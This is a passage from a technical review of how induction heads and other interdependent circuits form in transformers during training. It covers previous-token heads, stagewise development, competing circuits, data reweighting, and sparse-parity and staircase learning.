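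## Whether previous-token heads pay off on their own in natural text

In the labelling tasks behind the proofs, a previous-token head doesn't help until another head matches on the information it writes. English is different because its tokens come in phrases, which a previous-token head may help to predict on its own. If it does, gradient descent could build that head before any induction head exists, which would partly explain how the two form in language models despite depending on each other.

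### Predicting a phrase takes more than the current token

A small tokeniser might split the word "Linux" into "L", "in" and "ux". At "in", the residual stream initially holds only that token and its position. In English text, "ux" rarely follows "in", so a prediction from the current token alone gives "ux" almost no probability. The preceding "L" makes "ux" far more likely, but only an attention head can bring that information to the current position.

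A previous-token head does so without any help from the second layer. It adds $M t_{i-1}$ to the stream, and the output layer can read this directly. If $U$ is the matrix that turns the stream into a score for each possible next token, the scores are

$$U t_i + U M t_{i-1}.$$

The first term reflects which tokens tend to follow the current one, and the second adjusts the scores for the token before it. Perfect use of that extra token would lower the loss by

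$$H(\text{next} \mid \text{current}) - H(\text{next} \mid \text{current, previous}),$$

where $H$ is the average loss of the best possible prediction from the tokens listed. In Nanda's random-token test this difference is zero, whereas in ordinary text it is positive.

Even a small payoff of this kind makes a large difference while the circuit is weak. Suppose the first part in the three-part product model has an independent use of strength $\beta$:

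$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - a_1 a_2 a_3)^2 + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\,(1 - a_1)^2 .$$

The downhill slope for that part becomes

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_1} = a_2 a_3\,(1 - a_1 a_2 a_3) + \beta\,(1 - a_1).$$

With every part at 0.01, the first term is 0.0001. If $\beta$ is 0.01, the second term is about a hundred times larger, and the time for all three parts to reach 0.9 falls from 100 units to about 28. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it falls to just under 12. The plateau gets shorter but does not vanish, because the other two parts still depend on each other.

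One assumption of the model is that a previous-token head learned for its independent use is exactly the part that induction needs. A real head might learn to attend to the previous token only where this helps predict common phrases, which would leave it unreliable on new names.

### The order of events in a small language model

Finding out which part forms first requires closely spaced snapshots of a model as it trains on text. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer attention-only transformer with 3.4 million weights on about 5 billion tokens and saved it every 10 steps.

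They divided training into stages using the local learning coefficient, $\lambda$, which describes how freely the weights can vary without raising the loss. The volume of weights near a minimum whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum shrinks roughly like $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$. For an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum in $d$ dimensions, $\lambda$ is $d/2$, and directions that do not affect the loss make it smaller. They estimated $\lambda$ throughout training and placed a stage boundary wherever its curve levelled off. The definition applies only at a minimum, which a half-trained model has not reached, so the direct measurements in the table matter more than the boundaries.

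| Steps | Tokens seen by the end | What the model learned | How the team detected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | 0.09 billion | Which token tends to follow the current one | Predictions came close to the pair frequencies in the training text |
| 900–6,500 | 0.67 billion | Common phrases of three and four tokens | Loss fell on the last token of 1,000 such phrases, relative to ordinary text |
| 6,500–8,500 | 0.87 billion | Previous-token heads | Two first-layer heads attended more to the preceding token in random sequences |
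| 8,500–17,000 | 1.7 billion | Induction heads | Two second-layer heads scored higher on prefix matching, and in-context learning improved |
| 17,000–50,000 | 5.1 billion | No significant change found | |

Attention to the previous token began to rise before the stage in which induction heads formed and kept rising during it. In the second stage, while the model was learning phrases, some first-layer heads already attended slightly more to the previous token. The two heads that ended up in the circuit then strengthened over the third and fourth stages.

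The model's position codes, which a head needs to find the previous token, also became useful in the second stage. Setting them to zero made almost no difference to the loss before step 900, but raised it afterwards. By step 6,400, a single direction captured 94 percent of the variation among the codes, and this orderly arrangement should make it easier to attend to recent tokens. Learning to predict phrases thus seems to have produced useful position codes, which the induction circuit also needed.

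A one-layer model trained for comparison also began to use its position codes and improve on common phrases at step 900. Olsson and colleagues found that one-layer models form no induction heads, so the benefit of reading nearby tokens cannot depend on induction. The comparison does not show that the one-layer model formed a dedicated previous-token head.

What each ability requires may explain the sequence. A model without useful position codes can do little better than predict from the current token. Once the codes work, it can learn phrases and learn to attend to the previous position, and induction becomes much easier after that. On this reading, the stages are overlapping S-curves whose components become useful at different times. The boundaries are approximate, and the fourth stage lasted as long as the first three combined.

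The order is also more likely than the timing to hold for other models. Aoyama and colleagues' formula predicts that, with this batch size and context length, induction heads start to emerge after about 1,400 updates, far earlier than the fourth stage. This model is much smaller than any they used to fit the formula, and its vocabulary has only 5,000 tokens.

### Heads that did other work first

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, examined the individual heads of the same model. They replaced each head's output with its average and searched 100,000 samples of text for the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most. They sorted these tokens by the pattern that could have predicted them, such as a repeated sequence, a closing bracket or a common phrase.

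At step 8,500, just before the induction stage, the two heads that would become previous-token heads were already helping to predict common phrases. This is the most direct evidence in natural text that these heads are useful before the rest of the circuit exists. Removing them hurt the model's predictions more during the induction stage, as we would expect if the induction heads had begun to use their output. The same heads can therefore be useful on their own at first and later become part of a circuit whose parts depend on each other.

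The future induction heads were also helping with phrases at step 8,500, but this is weaker evidence about how induction begins. A head can predict a memorised phrase without comparing the current token with earlier marks or copying a new token to the output, so the match step may not have contributed to this help.

The two induction heads formed several thousand steps apart. The first-layer marks were already available when the second head formed, so a missing previous-token head cannot explain the delay. A second induction head may have been less useful because the first already handled many repetitions. The second head also became more specialised in patterns involving punctuation and code.

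Three further training runs each produced at least one previous-token head and one induction head, and two produced only one of each. Hoogland and colleagues had found the first four stages in all five of their runs, but some of these three runs lacked the third stage, in which $\lambda$ falls. That stage is therefore not necessary for induction.

These findings fit Nanda's comparison with the eye better than the random-token test did. In natural text, the previous-token head resembles the light-sensitive membrane because it first helps the model predict phrases, and an induction head can later use its output. Nanda's test still shows that the circuit can form without this earlier benefit.

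### Dates from three larger models

Xu looked for the same heads in public snapshots of three larger models. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers, while OLMoE is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its weights for each token. For each head, Xu compared the attention given to the relevant position with what that position would get if attention were spread evenly. Xu counted a head as an induction head if the ratio was at least 50.

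The paper dates the first induction heads of any kind separately from the heads that remained at the end of training. The table shows the first snapshot to meet each criterion, in billions of training tokens.

| Criterion | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| First induction head | 6 | 10 | 20 or earlier |
| Three induction heads | 6 | 23 | 20 |
| Thirty previous-token heads | 6 | 117 | 20 |
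| About two thirds of the final induction heads | 6 | 10 | 41 |
| All of the final induction heads | 80 | 3,048 | 1,677 |

The table shows when previous-token attention became widespread in OLMo, not when it first became available to an induction head. The previous-token criterion requires 30 heads, each giving the previous token at least 30 times the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly, while a circuit might need only one. The comparison is therefore misleading when it seems to show induction heads forming long before previous-token heads.

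The snapshots are also too far apart to show which kind of head forms first. Xu's main series for Pythia has no snapshots between 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens, but in a separate measurement at step 1,000, or about 2.1 billion tokens, one head already gave the right position 125 times as much attention as it would get if attention were spread evenly. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) likewise dates induction heads to around step 1,000 in seven Pythia models. The earliest public snapshot of OLMoE, at 20 billion tokens, already contains both previous-token and induction heads.

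Xu also reports that a third of the final induction heads were present at 0.5 billion tokens in Pythia and 2 billion in OLMo. Both points are earlier than those the paper gives for the first induction head, so they are best left aside. In all three models, induction appears within the first few percent of training, but these results cannot establish whether previous-token heads came first.

### How the same rule can produce both orders

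Muşat and colleagues proved that previous-token attention emerges last in their idealised model, but in the small language model it was visible before induction heads were. The training data can explain this difference. Previous-token attention can lower the loss directly, by improving the next prediction, or indirectly, by giving the match step better information to match on. The labelling task offers only the indirect benefit, so the gradient for previous-token attention is zero until matching begins. Natural text also offers the direct benefit from the start of training.

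Phrases may also provide a stronger early signal than repetition. A common phrase recurs throughout the training data, and the useful token is always in the same nearby position. The first signal for matching instead comes from an average over the whole context, which could be 1,024 tokens long in the model that Hoogland and colleagues trained. Matching could still come first if repetition were very reliable and phrases did little to help predict the next token.

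Part of the mismatch may come from the measurements. The proof tracks the strength of the weights, while the stages in the small language model are based mostly on attention patterns. A head with good matching weights would still score poorly on prefix matching if it had no clear previous-token information to read, so a late rise in that score does not show that the matching weights formed late.

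Hoogland and colleagues also measured how strongly each second-layer head's key weights could read from each first-layer head's output. For the heads that ended up in the circuit, this connection began to strengthen in the second stage, before any induction pattern was visible. This may be an early sign of matching, but the measure shows only that the second-layer head reads from where the first-layer head writes, not that it compares the current token with the earlier tokens recorded there.

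Aoyama and colleagues have nearly tested this question. Apart from the repetition, their artificial text reflected only word-pair statistics. Once the current token is known, the token before it therefore adds almost nothing for predicting the next one, so a previous-token head has little direct use. Induction heads could still form in models trained on this text, which agrees with Nanda's test.

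In their other result, no strong prefix-matching head formed once they removed the ordinary link between neighbouring tokens. This is poor evidence that previous-token heads must be useful before the rest of the circuit forms. A model can learn that link from the current token alone, so removing it did not eliminate an earlier use for those heads.

Those experiments measured whether induction heads formed, but not the order in which their parts did. A fuller test would keep repetition fixed and vary how much the previous token helps predict the next one. Researchers would need to save the model often and track the copying, matching and previous-token weights separately. If the explanation here is right, previous-token attention should shift from forming last towards forming first as its direct benefit grows, and the plateau should get shorter.

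A second experiment could train a model on natural text while blocking the direct route from first-layer heads to the output throughout training. Second-layer heads could still use the first-layer heads' output in their keys, so previous-token heads could help with induction but not improve phrase predictions directly. If the circuit took much longer to form, that would suggest that the heads' early use in predicting phrases matters. Blocking the route might slow training in other ways, so the experiment would need a control with an unrelated route blocked.

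### The heads change while the function persists

The heads that first perform induction are often not the ones that perform it at the end of training, so Xu found only about a third overlap between the early and final circuits. In OLMo, the mismatch came entirely from new heads joining, while Pythia and OLMoE also lost some early heads. OLMoE's two strongest early induction heads initially gave the right position 165 and 156 times as much attention as an even spread would. By the end, those ratios had fallen to 3 and 1.

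Heads that lost the attention pattern did not always lose their function, but three Pythia heads did. Xu switched off the early heads and measured accuracy on artificial repetitions. These three contributed 10.2 percentage points of accuracy when induction first appeared and nothing measurable at the end of training. By then they had become attention sinks, heads that put most of their attention on the first token and contribute little.

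One of OLMoE's two strongest early heads came to attend to the earlier copy of the current token instead of the token after it, and switching it off still caused a 3.1-point drop at the end of training. Another OLMoE head had attended to earlier copies throughout and never passed the test for induction, yet removing it caused a 3.2-point drop, compared with about 0.5 for random heads in the same layer. Xu considers finding the earlier copy to be a step of induction. The standard circuit has no head for this step, so these models may use a somewhat different method, or the heads may help indirectly.

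Later induction heads form more easily than the first ones. Other heads already mark each position with the previous token, and the model already handles many repetitions, so a new induction head can form without a new previous-token head. Evidence about which heads do induction in a finished model can therefore be a poor guide to how the circuit began.

The causal results come from one training run per model, and the final models predicted the repeated token correctly in only about 4 to 5 percent of the artificial sequences. A loss of 3 percentage points is large relative to that accuracy, but the test measures little of what these models can do with ordinary repeated text.

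## How rival and overlapping circuits delay or speed formation

A circuit gets a gradient only from predictions that the rest of the network still gets wrong. With the loss $-\log p$, the slope with respect to the correct token's score has size $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. If some other mechanism has raised $p$ from 0.01 to 0.99, the slope shrinks from 0.99 to 0.01, and the token does almost nothing to train the previous-token head, the match step or the copy step. Simpler mechanisms, such as an association stored in the weights or a rough count of the tokens so far, can fix many of the same errors, and they often form sooner because they have fewer parts.

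### How much gradient a memorised answer removes

Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) calculated the size of this effect in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*. They trained a two-layer transformer with one head per layer to complete a pair of tokens that had occurred earlier in the context. Common tokens had a usual partner, just as "Turing" often follows "Alan". The team kept assigning new random codes to the rare tokens so that the model could not memorise their partners.

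As in the earlier three-strength proof, symmetry reduces training to a few numbers, here 28, of which only four grew much. Three are the strengths of previous-token attention, matching and copying. The fourth is the strength of a direct path from the current token to the output, which stores the usual partners. When the team kept only the first three, accuracy on rare pairs was 75 percent, compared with 77 percent for the whole model. When they kept only two of those three, it was at most 5 percent. The direct path alone gave 99 percent accuracy on common pairs.

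The memorised solution has one part, so it forms first. Let $f_r$ be the share of queries that are rare tokens, and $f_v$ the share of common queries where the usual continuation is wrong.

| Query | Share of the data | Does the memorised solution get it right? |
|---|---|---|
| Rare token | $f_r$ | No, it has stored nothing |
| Common token, usual continuation | $(1-f_r)(1-f_v)$ | Yes |
| Common token, different continuation | $(1-f_r)f_v$ | No, it predicts the usual one |

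Once the memorised solution is in place, the second row contributes almost nothing to the induction circuit's gradient, and the other two contribute what they did before. The whole gradient is therefore multiplied by

$$f_r + (1 - f_r)\,f_v .$$

If both shares are 0.1, the factor is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$. Under plain gradient descent, parts that grow at 0.19 of their former rate take about 5.3 times as long. Adam would shorten this delay because it rescales small gradients.

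The proof assumes a large vocabulary, a fully formed memorised solution and a context in which the query's usual partner does not appear by chance in an unrelated pair. The training run the team describes in most detail had 90 percent rare tokens and no failed continuations, which makes the factor 0.9. That run is a reasonable check on which solution forms first, but a weak test of the delay's length.

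Repetition increases the gradient. If the relevant pair occurs $b$ times and unrelated pairs still make up nearly all of the context, the gradient is about $b$ times as large, because each copy provides the same evidence while the unrelated pairs cancel out on average. Five occurrences in a long context would bring the factor of 0.19 back to about 0.95. Repetition helps mainly when the model could not have predicted it from memory. A phrase like "of the" recurs often but soon provides little gradient for induction. The meaningless repeated letters that Chen and colleagues found among their influential samples have both advantages, since they repeat often and nothing stored in the weights predicts them.

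A rival can also prevent a circuit from forming. In the three-part product model with a weight decay rate of 0.005, parts that start at 0.01 are large enough to grow. If a memorised solution cuts their gradient to 19% of its former size, the threshold for growth rises from about 0.005 to about 0.026, and the same parts shrink to zero. The loss then stays near 0.095, although the finished circuit would bring it close to zero. Whether a circuit with mutually dependent parts forms therefore depends both on how useful it would be when finished and on which errors its rivals leave unfixed while it is still weak.

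### Three possible circuits in three layers

Induction circuits can also compete with one another. Each needs heads in two different layers, so a three-layer network with one head per layer can contain three versions. Musat and colleagues trained several thousand such networks on rare tokens only, where memorising does not help. They let only seven strengths change during training, and five of these started at zero. The other two were how strongly layer 2 matches on marks from layer 1 and how strongly layer 3 matches on marks from layer 2. Each started at a random value between 0 and 0.6.

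| Circuit | Where it marks the previous token | Where it matches and copies | Starting values that favoured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 1 and 2 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Both matches strong |
| Layers 1 and 3 | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 2 match strong |
| Layers 2 and 3 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 3 match strong |

The circuit in layers 2 and 3 tends to win when its own parts start out strong, but the circuit in layers 1 and 3 benefited from a strong match in layer 2, which it does not use. The team thinks this is because the two circuits starting in layer 1 share their previous-token attention, so progress on either one strengthens a part that the other uses. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 uses the same layers for different jobs and competes with both. A strong match in layer 3 might then help the circuit in layers 1 and 2 indirectly, by promoting a rival that holds back the circuit in layers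 1 and 3. Plots of individual runs appear to fit this account, but the team did not test it with a further intervention.

Circuits that shared a part did not always help each other. The two circuits that end in layer 3 share the strength that sends that layer's result to the output, but they still compete. This is apparently because each needs the layer 3 head to match on marks from a different layer.

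### A simpler solution that delays the better one

The memorised solution slows induction by removing errors that would otherwise drive the model to learn it. A partial solution can slow it further if it trains part of the network to do the wrong thing. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from Markov chains, where the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current one. Each sequence came from a new random chain with two or three possible tokens, so the model had to estimate the probabilities from the context.

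The simpler way to predict the next token is to count how often each token has occurred. The better way is to count which tokens followed earlier occurrences of the current token, as an induction head does if it averages over all its matches. After 1 2 1 2 1 2 1, for example, the first method slightly favours 1, while the second strongly favours 2.

The models quickly learned the single-token solution, and their loss plateaued at almost exactly the level that solution gives. The loss then dropped sharply as the pair-based solution replaced the single-token one. One-layer models never showed this second drop. When each token depended on the previous two, the models learned single-token counts first, then pair counts, then counts of three tokens.

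Edelman and colleagues tested whether learning the simpler solution first helps a model reach the pair-based one. They trained other models on chains for which single-token counts carry no information. These models learned the pair-based solution much faster and without a long plateau, even when tested on the original chains. The simpler solution therefore seems to delay the better one. Some doubt remains, because changing the chains also changes other statistics the model learns from.

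The team's simplified model suggests a reason for the delay. It has one set of weights for how far back the first layer attends and a matrix for matching in the second layer. The first gradient step moves the matrix towards the right solution but pushes the first layer mostly towards the current position. A first layer that attends to the current token, combined with a second layer that matches everything equally, is the single-token solution. Attending one position back becomes the strongest option only after the second step, when the matching matrix can use it. On the altered chains, the first layer is pulled less strongly towards the current position. However, the simplified model spent little or no time at the single-token solution, so its equations do not fully explain the plateau in the transformers.

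*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) explains why a network might stay at such a solution for so long. For a simplified transformer, the paper constructs weights that make predictions from fewer preceding tokens than the task requires. The gradient at these weights approaches zero as the sequences get longer and the weights get larger. A network can thus get stuck at weights that already make fairly good predictions, whereas the flat region in the product model was around zero, where no part worked.

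### A temporary strategy that shares a layer with its successor

A rival can also speed up induction. In a 2025 paper, Singh and colleagues used a version of the labelling task in which each of the 12,800 characters kept the same label throughout training. The context always included another drawing of the query's character with its label. The model could therefore either read the answer from the context or memorise the labels.

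The induction circuit appeared first and later faded. Its replacement was a hybrid that the team calls context-constrained in-weights learning. The model stores in its weights which label belongs to the query's character, then finds that label in the context and copies it. When the label was missing from the context, accuracy was only 0.08 percent.

Swapping the labels in the context shows which strategy determines the model's answer. Suppose A always had label 0 and B label 1 in training, and the model now sees A 1 B 0 A. Induction predicts 1, while the hybrid predicts 0. Both strategies were present between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, and over that period the model's answers gradually shifted from following induction to following the hybrid.

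The two strategies use almost the same second layer. During the induction stage, the first-layer heads at each label attend to the previous token, but later they attend to the label itself. Singh and colleagues suspect that these heads then convert the label into a code for its usual character, which would let the second layer match and copy as before. They could not confirm this directly.

The evidence that the strategies share the second layer is stronger. When the team replaced the second layer in earlier snapshots with the one from the end of training, snapshots taken after the initial plateau behaved almost the same as before. When they instead fixed the first layer as it was at some point in training, the balance between the strategies stayed as it was at that point.

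This shared layer helps explain how induction could appear at all. When the team reassigned the labels in every sequence, so that only induction could solve the task, training stalled on the long plateau described earlier. The team ended the plateau by using a trained second layer from a network in which the hybrid had already replaced induction.

The borrowed layer might have kept something from its earlier induction stage, so the team trained another network on data that only the hybrid strategy could solve. Its second layer still enabled a new network to learn induction if they took it between 9.8 million and 31.5 million sequences into training. Before that the layer was not developed enough, and afterwards it had probably become too specialised. They also trained snapshots of this network further on data that allowed both strategies. Induction appeared for a while when they started from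 early snapshots, but not from late ones.

These results seem to contradict the gradient factor, which implies that induction forms fastest when nothing can be memorised. The effect of a rival depends on whether induction can use what it builds. In the two-layer model that Musat and colleagues studied, memorisation used a direct path from input to output, which does not help induction. The hybrid strategy builds a match step and a copy step that induction can use, and it removes induction's gradient only later, once the hybrid strategy works well. In the Markov chain task, the simpler solution also used the same layers as the better one, but it pushed the first layer towards the wrong position.

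Singh and colleagues call this mixture of cooperation and competition "strategy coopetition", and they reproduced it in a toy model with the loss

$$L = (L_1 + \mu)\,L_2 + \alpha\,\lVert a \otimes d \rVert^2 .$$

Here $L_1$ is the error of the induction strategy, which needs the vectors $a$, $b$ and $c$, and $L_2$ is the error of the hybrid, which needs $d$, $b$ and $c$. The shared vectors $b$ and $c$ stand for the second layer, while $a$ and $d$ stand for the two uses of the first. The last term penalises having both uses at once. The downhill direction for $a$ is

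$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = -L_2\,\frac{\partial L_1}{\partial a} - 2\alpha\,\lVert d \rVert^2 a .$$

The first term trains induction only in proportion to the error the hybrid leaves. The second term pushes $a$ back towards zero as $d$ grows. In the simulations, $a$ was learned first because it had 20 entries and $d$ had 160. When $\mu$ is 0.1, even a perfect induction circuit leaves some loss for $d$ to reduce, and $d$ eventually replaces $a$. The induction circuit persists when $\mu$ is zero, because a perfect one then leaves nothing for $d$ to improve.

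This suggested that induction would last if the data made it as accurate as the hybrid. In the original task, induction had to match two different drawings of the same character. When the team used the same drawing in both the context and the query, induction no longer faded. It also showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer network, but fading is slow in networks of that size, and the run was too short to rule it out.

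Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found a similar race when they varied the number of Markov chains, $K$, that a model could memorise. Each sequence came from one of these chains and used ten possible tokens. The model could either estimate the probabilities from the context with an induction head, or recognise the chain and recall its stored probabilities. When $K$ was small, the model memorised the chains and never formed an induction head. Above a first threshold, an induction head formed, and the time this took did not depend on $K$. Memorisation still replaced it later unless $K$ was also above a second, higher threshold.

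Gibson and colleagues attribute the first threshold to a race between the two circuits. If the memorising circuit wins, no induction head forms, even though one would have formed on schedule with a larger set of chains. In this task, the induction circuit and the final memorising circuit shared the first layer rather than the second, with both using previous-token attention.

### Changing the data to choose the circuit

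If the remaining errors determine which circuit grows, changing how much each error counts should change the outcome. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, tried this on the two-layer language model that Hoogland and colleagues had studied. They first estimated how each attention head would respond if a particular token in the training text counted slightly more towards the loss. The response they measured was how freely the head's weights can vary without raising the loss, a quantity closely related to the local learning coefficient. If $\chi$ is the table of these responses, a small change $dh$ in the data produces a change $d\mu = \chi\,dh$ in the heads. Working backwards with the pseudo-inverse $\chi^{+}$ gives the smallest change in the data that should produce a desired change in the heads:

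$$dh = \chi^{+}\,d\mu .$$

For the induction circuit, the calculation picked out mainly tokens that complete a pair seen earlier in the context. Wang and Murfet then retrained the model from scratch, giving these tokens zero, one, two or four times their usual weight, with four runs per weight. With zero weight, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With double or fourfold weight, they formed earlier and matched more strongly. Models trained with the usual weight usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those trained with fourfold weight often had three.

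Previous-token heads were also much weaker when the selected tokens did not count. Earlier evidence suggested that these heads help predict phrases. That use may start their development, but in this model it did not seem to be enough to develop them fully. Some of the excluded tokens may have belonged to common phrases, which would exaggerate the effect.

A circuit can also learn from near-copies. In the HAPAX experiments, Şahin and colleagues trained another model with pairs that had similar codes excluded too, such as "National" with and without a space before it. This stricter rule excluded 52.5 percent of tokens and cut accuracy at repeating random sequences by 89 percent relative to the normal model, compared with 66 percent under the looser rule.

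Changing the data early in training can have lasting effects. *What Should Data Teach?* (2026) describes models whose early training text was selected to build a circuit for reading information from the context. These models still had an advantage on held-out text after ordinary training had continued to 100 billion tokens. In a separate model with 350 million weights, building this circuit early also improved later memorisation, so each kind of learning can help the other.

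Wang and Murfet also used data to choose between two complete solutions. They trained transformers to decide whether a string of brackets is correctly nested. The training data left out every string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, such as ")(", so a model could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by just counting the brackets. The omitted strings show which rule it learned, because only a model that counts accepts them.

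With the original data, accuracy on the omitted strings averaged 31 percent across 100 runs, and most models had learned to count. The team then added strings that were correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end. Both rules reject these strings, yet average accuracy fell to 0.4 percent and all 100 models learned to count. Adding a different set of strings, which had nearly equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but mostly in the wrong order, raised the average to about 50 percent. Both rules also gave the same answer on every string in this set.

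According to the theory behind the method, training favours the solution with the lower local learning coefficient when solutions have equal loss. The first set of strings raised this coefficient for models that check nesting and hardly changed it for models that count, as Wang and Murfet had predicted. The second set was meant to raise the coefficient for counting, but it lowered it for both solutions, and by more for nesting. The intervention therefore worked for a different reason than they had planned.

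## Mechanisms with more than two or three parts

The induction circuit has about three parts that depend on each other, and at least one of them can lower the loss slightly before the others form. A mechanism with more parts might have no part that helps before the rest have formed. Researchers study how much harder such a mechanism is to learn by using tasks in which they can set how many things must be right at once.

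### Sparse parity: no reward for a partial answer

In the sparse parity task, the input is a string of $n$ random bits, each written as +1 or −1. The answer is the product of $k$ of them, so flipping any one of those $k$ bits flips the answer. The network trains on inputs and their answers, and has to learn which bits matter.

Suppose the answer is the product of bits 2, 5 and 9, and a network has found bits 2 and 5. Their product matches the answer only when bit 9 is +1, which happens half the time, so the network does no better than guessing. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) explains that the product of any wrong set of bits has zero correlation with the answer, even if the set is missing only one bit.

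About $k \log n$ examples contain enough information to identify the relevant bits, and without noise in the answers, solving a system of linear equations finds them quickly. Gradient descent instead relies on averages over examples. With noisy answers, the number of computational steps it needs grows at least as fast as $n$ raised to a power proportional to $k$, whatever the network's architecture.

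Neural networks still learned small versions of the task. Barak and colleagues tried fifteen combinations of architecture and size on inputs of 10, 20 and 30 bits, with two to four relevant bits. With a suitable learning rate, every combination reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of its runs. A simplified transformer was less reliable, needing the Adam optimiser and at least 16 examples per step. Most loss curves had a long plateau and then a sharp drop.

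### The faint signal in the first gradient

Barak and colleagues explain where the first useful gradient comes from with a single ReLU neuron, which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that is positive and zero otherwise. If every weight starts at 1 and the loss rewards correlation with the answer $y$, the downhill slope for weight $i$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,y\,x_i\,g(x)\,\bigr],$$

where $g(x)$ is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is not. If bit $i$ is relevant, multiplying $y$ by $x_i$ cancels that bit and leaves a product of $k-1$ bits. Otherwise, it gives a product of $k+1$ bits. The neuron is active when most bits are +1, and such a majority vote correlates more strongly with short products than with long ones. The relevant weights therefore have larger slopes.

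The table gives the sizes of these slopes for 31 bits.

| Relevant bits | Slope for a relevant weight | Slope for an irrelevant weight |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.072 | 0.0025 |
| 4 | 0.0025 | 0.00028 |

Increasing the number of relevant bits from two to four makes the gap between the slopes about 31 times smaller. The number of examples needed to detect the gap through sampling noise grows as the inverse square of the gap, so it rises about a thousandfold. In general, with $k$ relevant bits, the gap shrinks like $n^{-(k-1)/2}$ and the number of examples grows like $n^{k-1}$.

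The training runs did not behave like a random search, although a random search could also take this long. A random search is most likely to succeed at the start, but none of a million runs finished unusually early. The finishing time depended mostly on the initial weights and much less on which examples the network saw. The weights also moved steadily away from their starting values throughout the plateau.

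The team proved that a plateau occurs in a simplified network that multiplies $k$ weighted sums together, each over its own share of the bits. As in the product model, the slope for each part is a product of the other parts' strengths. When such a network is large and has three or more parts, its error stays above 49 percent for almost all of the training time.

### Staircases have an intermediate reward

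A target can depend on the same bits and be much easier to learn if some of them are useful before the rest. Compare these two functions of four relevant bits hidden among $d$ inputs:

$$h_1 = b_1 + b_1 b_2 + b_1 b_2 b_3 + b_1 b_2 b_3 b_4, \qquad h_2 = b_1 b_2 b_3 b_4 .$$

The first is called a staircase because each term adds one new input to those in the previous term. The second is a pure parity. The table shows the lowest average squared error a network can achieve if it uses only the first few relevant bits.

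| Bits used | Staircase | Pure parity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 |
| $b_1$ | 3 | 1 |
| $b_1, b_2$ | 2 | 1 |
| $b_1, b_2, b_3$ | 1 | 1 |
| All four | 0 | 0 |

Each bit of the staircase lowers the error as soon as the network uses it and makes the next bit easier to find. The gradient for the weight on $b_2$ includes the average of the product of $b_1 b_2 \cdot b_2 = b_1$ and the neuron's response. At the start, the response barely depends on $b_1$, so this average is small. After the network learns to use $b_1$, the average is large, and $b_2$ is as easy to find as $b_1$ was.

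*The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) proved that a wide two-layer network can learn a function from a number of examples proportional to the number of inputs, $d$, only if the function's terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new input. This condition is also sufficient for almost every choice of coefficients. The terms need not form a single chain. For example, $b_1 + b_2 + b_3 + b_4 + b_1 b_2 b_3 b_4$ meets the condition because the network can find each input separately before learning their product. The function $b_1 + b_1 b_2 + b_3 b_4$ does not meet it, since its last term introduces two new inputs.

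A year later, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, extended this to functions with larger steps. They define a function's leap as the largest number of new inputs that any term adds, using the order of terms that makes this number smallest. The staircase has leap 1 and the four-bit parity has leap 4. They conjecture that, apart from logarithmic factors, the number of training steps grows like

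$$d^{\max(\text{leap}-1,\;1)} .$$

With 100 inputs, this gives about 100 steps for the staircase and a million for the parity, ignoring constants. Adding the single term $b_1 b_2$ to the parity reduces its leap to 2 and lowers the estimate to about 100 steps. The largest leap therefore affects training time far more than the number of relevant inputs does.

Abbe and colleagues illustrated this with a function that depends on 14 of its 100 input bits, and whose terms add one, four, four and then five new bits. The error fell in drops, with plateaus between them while the network learned the next group of bits. They proved a version of the conjecture only for certain functions of normally distributed inputs, using a two-layer network whose layers they trained separately.

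These results assume that the inputs are independent, which makes parity as hard as possible. Barak and colleagues cite earlier proofs that networks can learn parities efficiently when the inputs are distributed less evenly. Real data contain many correlations that could make a partial mechanism useful, so the difficulty of learning a pure parity is closer to a worst case than to a prediction of how hard real mechanisms are to learn.

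### Repeated look-ups in transformers

The induction circuit looks up one earlier token. In the k-hop induction task, the model has to repeat this look-up $k$ times, starting each one from the result of the last. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) studies a related task called k-fold composition, in which some of the links are in the context and the model has to learn the others. For example, the text might say that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday. To work out when John plays, the model also has to know that a quarterback plays football.

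In the formal task, there are $N$ items and $2k$ tables, each of which sends every item to a different one. The model applies a hidden table $\pi_1$, which is the same in every example, then a table $\sigma_1$ from the context, and so on:

$$f(\sigma, x) = \sigma_k\bigl(\pi_k(\cdots \sigma_1(\pi_1(x)) \cdots)\bigr).$$

The context tables are new and random in every example. A model that knows all but one of the hidden tables and guesses the missing one at random does no better than chance, much like a network that has found all but one of the bits that determine a parity.

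A transformer can represent the solution for $k$ hops with $\log_2 k + 1$ layers, because each layer after the first can double the number of look-ups. The first layer computes single hops (one hidden table followed by one context table). The second joins two single hops into a double hop, and the third joins two double hops, so five layers are enough for 16 hops.

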